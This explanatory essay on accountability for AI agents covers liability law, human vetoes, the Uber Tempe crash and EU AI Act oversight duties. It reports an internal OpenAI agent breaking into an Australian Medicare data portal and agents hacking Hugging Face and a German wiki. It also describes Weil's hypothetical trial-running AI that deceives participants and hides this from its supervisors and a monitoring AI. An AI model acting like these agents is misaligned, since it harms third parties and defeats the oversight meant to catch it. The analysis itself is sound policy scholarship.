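The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least $5 billion, or $10 billion if victims had only a 50% chance of suing successfully. Higher damages would make no difference, since the firm couldn't pay the original $20 billion. Other remedies Shavell lists are extending liability to a party with some control over the firm, requiring a minimum level of assets, regulating safety directly, and imposing criminal liability.

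A veto works as well at a poor firm as at a rich one. But Shavell's rules come from a public authority, while many vetoes over AI agents belong to the firm that runs the agents. A firm with too little reason to be careful also has too little reason to install a good veto or accept the delays it causes, so a regulator may have to require the veto and check that it works.

Damages can't reverse a death, however much a firm is able to pay. Under strict liability, damages have to equal the harm to give the firm the right incentive, and no payment to a dead person's family does that in any ordinary sense. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) shows that, for risks potential victims can partly avoid, negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury. The best policy in such cases may add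 regulation beforehand. Liability is therefore better suited to losses that money can make good, such as a week of lost car-hire bookings, than to harms like a fatal dose of radiation.

### The Medicare portal breach

Accountability can't begin until somebody notices the harm and tells the people it affects. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another government body.

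OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, three months after the breach itself.

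The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident itself "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). If the agent had taken patients' records, the same delay would have left those patients unwarned for at least 83 days.

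OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. The Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. It also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents quickly. The breach has led to an explanation and plans for better law, but both came late and depended on OpenAI reviewing its own records.

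Other incidents involving OpenAI's agents show the same dependence. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation into a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They said that OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. When a group of agents hijacked a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the news agency Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

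A company that reports an incident takes on costs that it might avoid by staying silent. Suppose an incident will cost a company $10 million if it becomes known, and there is a 25% chance that it will come out anyway. Staying silent then costs $2.5 million on average. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the company would face an additional penalty of more than $30 million when a concealed incident comes out. Even a penalty that large doesn't address incidents the company hasn't noticed.

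### Why liability might still suit AI

Weil's best argument for liability is that it doesn't require anyone to agree on the risk beforehand. Some researchers think advanced AI threatens human survival, while others consider such fears overblown. A regulator who writes rules has to adopt some estimate of the risk, and so does anyone who designs a veto, since the decision to block depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Under liability, a firm that believes its system is safe can proceed, but must pay if it turns out to be wrong, so it will owe little if the fears are overblown.

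Liability protects people who have no dealings with the firm and so can't take their business elsewhere. It also gives the firm a reason to keep looking for new precautions after it has met every written rule. Weil thinks this requires strict liability, because courts examine negligence narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy vehicle. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all.

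The argument depends on firms judging their own risks reasonably well. A firm that wrongly thinks its system is safe will take too little care until the harm occurs, and a judgment-proof firm may take too little care even if it knows the danger. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who raise similar doubts. By his account, they see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives, and they don't think it can deal with very large harms.

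### Making firms pay for near misses

Weil agrees that existing law fails for catastrophes. No court can enforce a judgment that bankrupts the defendant, and a large enough disaster could stop the courts from working. He therefore wants firms to pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them, through *punitive damages* (damages on top of compensation).

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which is $2 billion in expected harm. Split among the participants, that would give each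 another $20 million.

Courts would have to depart from settled practice to award these damages. Punitive damages normally require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs will be unable to provide in most cases of AI harm. Courts also resist punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and this one would be 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

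The 0.2% is harder to defend. If the jury had chosen 0.1%, the award would have been $1 billion, and at 0.4% it would have been $4 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it weakens his argument that liability needs no agreement on risk. The jury would have to estimate the same catastrophic risk that experts dispute, whereas a court can count the losses from ordinary harms.

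The award needed also depends on how often near misses happen. If only one deployment in ten at this level of risk led to a near miss and a lawsuit, a firm would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. Shavell's multiplier would raise the award to $20 billion. The firm worth $1 billion couldn't pay even the original $2 billion, so the proposal would work mainly on large developers.

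Weil accepts that liability doesn't work well if a smaller accident is unlikely to come before a catastrophe, because firms may then take more risk than is good for society. They may also do so if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones. For example, a company might teach a system not to deceive trial participants without changing whatever led it to deceive its supervisors. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

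### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that legislatures require insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. The firm then starts paying for the risk as soon as it deploys the system, and it has to agree terms with an insurer that may be more cautious than it is. If the firm can't find affordable cover and its investors won't put up enough capital instead, it can't deploy. This gives the insurer something close to a veto over the whole system, though not over its individual actions. Weil calls this a bit of a hybrid of liability and prior regulation.

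The law has to make the insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof firm wouldn't choose it. In the earlier example, full cover at a fair price costs $20 million a year but saves the owners an expected loss of only $1 million. Once they have to buy it, the precaution pays for itself because it removes the risk and therefore the $20 million premium. Cover of $4 billion, rather than the full $20 billion, is enough, because together with the firm's own $1 billion at stake it brings the expected loss to $5 million a year, the price of the precaution.

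Insurance premiums can reward precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken it. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm saves nothing by being careful. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Shavell notes that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, which leaves the customer with some reason to take care. But a firm worth $1 billion can't pay much of a $20 billion loss. It may also be difficult to inspect an AI system well enough to price its risks when its developers don't fully understand it.

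Private insurance may also fall short for the largest risks. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements, where it is relatively easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. For nuclear accidents, the state often has to cover losses above a ceiling. Tran questions what would justify using public money to cover private AI risks like this without a clear public benefit. Weil wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, so he rejects the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The act capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure themselves up to the cap.

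### Using liability and rules together

In Shavell's model, using liability and regulation together is generally best. Each firm must meet a minimum standard and pay for any harm it causes. The prospect of paying leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability and spare the safer firms some unnecessary expense.

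He illustrates this with parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation were the only control, the best standard would require each of them to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes the best standard as follows:

| Assets of each party | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Who spends more than the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Everyone who could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
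| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Everyone who could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Nobody |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so regulation alone does just as well. Similarly, the firm that could cause $20 billion of harm with $1 billion in assets will do only what the rules require about that risk. Liability can still make it careful about smaller accidents it could pay for. At the other extreme, if every party could pay in full and victims always sued, liability alone would be best.

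The same reasoning supports combining hard blocks with accountability. A hospital's pump can block a grossly excessive dose, while the prospect of being held accountable for mistakes encourages clinicians to take care with doses below the limit. This only works if clinicians can still be held liable for doses the pump allows. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, meeting a minimum requirement doesn't excuse someone from liability.

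Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, firms can pay and victims do sue, but nobody knows exactly how much care a court will require. Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut expected harm from $20 million to $10 million. If the firm thinks a court is 40% likely to find it negligent whether or not it takes the precaution, its expected payments fall by only $4 million, so it won't take it. Uncertainty can also make a firm too careful. Once expected harm is down to $10 million, spending another $3 million might prevent only $1 million more harm. But if that spending also removes the 40% chance of being found negligent, the firm will do it, because it saves $4 million in expected payments.

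In the 1987 version of the paper, Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of very little uncertainty and genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, since courts had little experience of what precautions it needed. In their model, a firm takes too little care when the uncertainty is large enough. They show that a safety standard can correct this, and that the standard should again be lower than if it were the only control. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that the proof needed one more mild assumption.

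The standard of reasonable care is less settled for AI agents than for cars, which makes agents more like genetic engineering in 1987. As courts decide more cases about agents, firms will better understand what the standard requires, and uncertainty about it will become a weaker reason for adding rules. Shavell's reasons will still hold, because even under a settled standard a firm may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and a victim may not know that an agent has broken in.

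## Who is blamed when someone held a veto and did not use it?

After an accident, investigators often find one person who could have stopped the harmful action and didn't. Giving somebody a veto makes them answerable for every action they let through. Under a consent default they have approved each action, while under an exception default their silence counts as permission, even for actions they never looked at. A developer who accepts 97% of a coding agent's prompts has formally approved all those commands, though he may have read very few.

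### The death in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by software that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

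| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
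| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never recognized that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators often encountered them.

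Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent false vetoes, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause took up 1 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. During it, the software held back emergency braking while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator that the pause had begun. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to reduce the severity of a crash.

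The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on and its sensors working ideally. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

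Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

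Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then cut this to one, which let it run more cars, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

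The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light supervision of testing. The NTSB doesn't determine legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

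The criminal law treated the operator and the company differently. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reason in her short letter, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that with nobody else in the car, an accident was "not a question of if but when".

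Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), and Arizona's governor suspended its testing. When it resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December, it had removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's braking on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. Those changes show that much of the danger had been under the company's control.

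### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, protecting the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

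In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them on other aircraft. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. Uber's design similarly treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

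Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already identified the manufacturer's fault. The operators also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, only partly fits Elish's idea that operators get blamed for failures they had little control over. She had a clear view and a brake pedal, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber decided how the software behaved, how many people sat in the car and whether anyone checked on them. Elish's examples show that operators can be blamed too much, though a few famous accidents can't establish how often this happens.

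### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested people's reactions more systematically. In the first of five studies, 786 participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on scales that went up to 100.

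In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened, swerving into the pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who made the mistake about 64 points more blame than the other driver, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, a missed veto. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. All five studies found that participants blamed the human more, but the difference ranged from 2.6 to 17.5 points.

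Participants blamed the human more than the machine whether the human was driving or supervising, so having the last chance to prevent the crash didn't explain the extra blame. In the first two studies, they blamed the second driver slightly less than the main driver, and in the other three the role made little or no difference. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 preprint of the work, reports that participants considered the humans and machines equally competent, so perceived competence doesn't explain the extra blame either.

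The human's presence also reduced the blame on the machine and its maker. In the second study, their blame rating was 75.6 when a fully automated car hit a pedestrian. It fell to 59.5 when the machine made the same mistake and a human supervisor with a veto failed to correct it.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix such cars, and that national safety rules may be necessary. Real jurors hear evidence and arguments for weeks, so their verdicts could differ from quick ratings of a short story. Still, a company that expects this reaction has a reason to put a person in the loop even if they can't do much.

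### Can it be that nobody is responsible?

Some philosophers worry about the opposite outcome, in which blame can't fairly fall on anyone. Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Together their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
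2. A machine that learns acts partly on what it has learned, so its makers and users can't fully predict or control what it does.
3. Its makers and users are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine isn't responsible either. Sparrow argues that nobody could meaningfully punish it.
5. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

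A human veto can make someone responsible for an AI system's action even if nobody could have predicted that action when the system was built, because the reviewer sees it coming and can stop it. This holds only if the reviewer can also foresee the harm. If a harmful command looks exactly like a harmless one, the reviewer can't foresee the harm any better than the system's maker could. The veto then gives people someone to blame who isn't responsible, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. If the reviewer could have recognized the harm and stopped it, they are responsible for failing to stop the act, but not for the act itself.

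Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. One reply is that the argument's first step is too strict. The owner of a dangerous dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is responsible for letting it loose. Likewise, a company that releases a machine it knows to be unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that today's robots act under human supervision and for human purposes, so we should look for responsibility among the people who direct them and can stop or change them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies.

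The reply about risk is most convincing for products like Uber's car, because the company knew its software would make mistakes. It is weaker if a maker takes every reasonable precaution and the machine still does something nobody could have anticipated. The harm may then be nobody's fault, as can happen with an unforeseeable illness, though the law can still make somebody pay for it.

People at Uber had chosen to discard the tracking history, add the pause and remove the second operator, so Tempe wasn't a case of this kind. Blame was hard to assign because many people had contributed to the crash, but only one of them had been in the driver's seat.

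### Does accountability make people more careful?

People might use a veto better if they expected to answer for it. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated flying task. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, either overall or on a specific goal. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for making accurate decisions showed less automation bias. Those who expected to answer for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not show the same improvement.

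Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told airline pilots flying simulated flights that they were accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots also already answer for every flight, so the experimenters' instruction may have added little. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that there is surprisingly little research on how the two interact.

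Research suggests why the kind of accountability matters. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they learn beforehand that they will have to explain *how* they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that instead. Making a reviewer more accountable may therefore make them less careful if they know the boss wants every release approved.

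Uber's operators had little reason to expect questions about their attention. Vasquez was rewarded for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Software can also make people feel less responsible, and Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if decision-support systems have this effect on their users. A threat of punishment after a crash can't do much to keep someone attentive if they feel that the machine is making the decisions.

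### Blame for misses but not for false vetoes

Accountability can also make people too cautious. A reviewer who cares only about their own interests compares what a miss and a false veto would cost them personally, not what each would cost everyone. If a false veto costs the reviewer $f$ and a miss costs them $m$, they will block an action whenever its probability of harm is above

$$\frac{f}{f+m}$$

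This is the earlier blocking threshold with the reviewer's own losses in place of the real ones. If nobody blames the reviewer for a false veto, $f$ is zero and they will block anything that carries any risk.

Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does $10,000 of damage and letting a fraudulent one through does $90,000. The reviewer should block payments that are more than 10% likely to be fraudulent. But if the reviewer would lose a $50,000 job for letting a fraudulent payment through and face only $50 worth of trouble for stopping a legitimate one, they will block any payment that is more than about 0.1% likely to be fraudulent. They will stop many payments they should have let through, at the customers' expense.

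Doctors report behaving like this when they fear lawsuits. In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems. The doctors had an interest in describing the lawsuits as harmful, so the true effect may be smaller. The Patriot shootdowns led to a similar overcorrection, if Hawley is right that the ban on firing without permission effectively removed the system from combat.

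It makes sense to examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, including those that led to no harm, and ask whether each was reasonable given what the reviewer knew. Punishing every false veto would not solve the problem, because a veto can be a good decision even if the action would have been harmless.

A reviewer in a company that is rushing to release a product may instead block too little, because a false veto annoys colleagues and customers straight away, while a missed one may cause no harm for years. Social workers who use risk scores face pressure in both directions. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that people blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

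### When blame for an unused veto is fair

It is fair to blame someone for not using a veto only if they had enough information, time and authority for it to have worked, and if they did worse than others would have in the same position. Accident investigators sometimes use a *substitution test*, in which they consider whether a similarly trained person might well have made the same mistake. Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial approved a dangerous command, so if one of them had done this on a live system, it would make little sense to single that person out for blame.

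*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they follow it even though they know of that evidence. The article regards the weak form as plausibly negligent. That seems right for a reviewer who had time to look and didn't, but not for one who had 30 seconds for a five-minute check, because evidence a reviewer has no time to read isn't easily available.

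Vasquez does poorly by these standards. She could have seen Herzberg and braked, and Uber's rules banned phones in the car. Anyone's attention drifts after hours of watching a reliable machine, but she chose to stream a television show. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, which makes her conduct less surprising but doesn't excuse it. Those cases also made the danger foreseeable to Uber, yet it still relied on a single person whom it rarely checked.

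Holding Vasquez responsible need not reduce Uber's responsibility, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Htin would make the company's responsibility explicit in law, so that a company would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. It would have to train its operators for the machine's failures and sometimes slow the decision down, for example by having a judge write down their reasoning before seeing a risk score. A reviewer who can't check properly also has a responsibility to say so. Once they do, most of the blame for leaving the job unchanged belongs to whoever could have changed it.

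### Putting a name on each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision about an AI system have a named owner. Before acting, the organisation would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Afterwards, it would add what happened. The record would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

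This proposal differs from a moral crumple zone in where it puts the name. At Tempe, the only obvious person to name was the one in the driver's seat. Under the proposal, the decisions to remove the second operator and to test without Volvo's emergency braking would each have had a named owner too. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the owner to be senior enough for the name to mean something. They say the purpose is to stop decisions from disappearing into committees, not to make one person answer for the failure of a whole institution.

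They also want any review to judge the decision rather than its outcome. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would be "defended by its record", while ignoring a warning without giving a written reason would not. They warn that drawing this line in the wrong place produces "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick". Reviewers may find it hard to set the outcome aside. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision, made with the same information, as worse when it had turned out badly. A record written beforehand helps by showing what the owner knew, but reviewers who know the outcome may still be swayed by it.

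Nobody could sign off on each of the thousands of commands an AI agent runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead give every agent a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. The owner would then answer for what the agent is able to do and for leaving it running, because a person can control both but may have no real chance to stop a single command in the middle of the night.

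## Do laws require a veto, a record for later, or both?

A company can name an owner for each of its agents without any law telling it to. Where lawmakers have stepped in, some rules require that a person or device be able to block a dangerous action. Others leave the action alone and require evidence that an investigator or a court can use afterwards. The main rules compare as follows in early December 2026:

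| Rule | Power to block | Evidence for later review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People must be able to override and stop the system; two people must confirm some biometric matches | Automatic logs, incident reports | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Disclosure in court, compensation | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
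| US market access rule | Brokers must block bad orders automatically | Records and a yearly review | In force since 2011 |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Senior officials must approve some weapons; commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | Testing and review | Version of January 2023 |
| California SB 833 | People would approve an AI's actions in critical infrastructure | Real-time monitoring | Bill introduced in 2025 |
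| California SB 53 | None | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure (Annex III), and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar means.

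Disregarding an output before anyone acts on it is a veto, pressing the stop button interrupts an action, and reversing an output is a rollback. The article does not generally require a person to approve outputs before they take effect, so a company can let the system act and have a person step in when necessary. If the system acts faster than anyone can react, whether this arrangement satisfies the law depends on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively overseen".

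The law sets a consent default for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they work independently, both will confirm only 1 in 25, but if the second follows the first, the figure is still 1 in 5. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards have obvious uses for this technology, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty, so the exemption may remove the second check where it matters most.

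The Act also requires a record. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the company or authority using the system to keep its logs for at least six months.

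*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work and exercise oversight. Two names in a log show who confirmed a match, but not whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer or whether either spent more than a few seconds on it. An inspector would need that information to tell whether the veto was working or just a formality.

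The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days to respond, and EU product law lets them take a dangerous product off the market, so a report about one incident can lead to a veto over all further use.

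The deadline starts only when someone notices the incident. A similar rule would not have made OpenAI find the Medicare portal breach sooner, though it could have shortened the 29 days the company then took to tell Australia.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The postponement expressly covers the chapter containing the oversight and logging duties, but not the one on incident reports. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still gives the same dates for reporting. This makes sense because providers can't owe reports on high-risk systems until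 the rules defining those systems apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. A system already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system that nobody can properly override.

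The amendments also narrow which products count. AI is a *safety component* if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves convenience or performance does not qualify, so a lift company would not need a stop function for software that only shortens waiting times. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends a good deal on how its provider describes it. The regulation also moves machinery into the part of Annex I that already covers cars, trains and aircraft, a group that includes many of the machines that can kill someone in seconds. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to that group, so any similar duty has to come from the law for each sector.

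### A liability law that gives weight to missing vetoes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation after harm. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a system without the required means of stopping it could fall under this presumption, and the provider would have to rebut it. The missing veto would then help the victim win the case, but only after the harm had occurred.

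The directive also covers products meant to prevent damage, such as a safety filter sold separately. When deciding whether such a product is defective, a court must consider any failure to serve that purpose. A false veto is less likely to lead to a claim, because the directive compensates injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, while a wrongly blocked action usually causes only delay or financial loss. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to make a block too strict, just as a reviewer who is blamed only for misses will stop too much.

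The manufacturer owes the victim no less because another person's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective car hits a pedestrian because its software failed and its safety driver was looking away, the manufacturer still owes the pedestrian the full amount, though national law may let it recover part of it from someone else. This limits how far a company can use a human operator as a moral crumple zone, at least in a civil claim. But a court may reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, for example by approving the action that hurt them.

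A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex. But a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act requires users to keep logs for only six months. The log that shows what an overseer saw may therefore be deleted before anyone asks for it.

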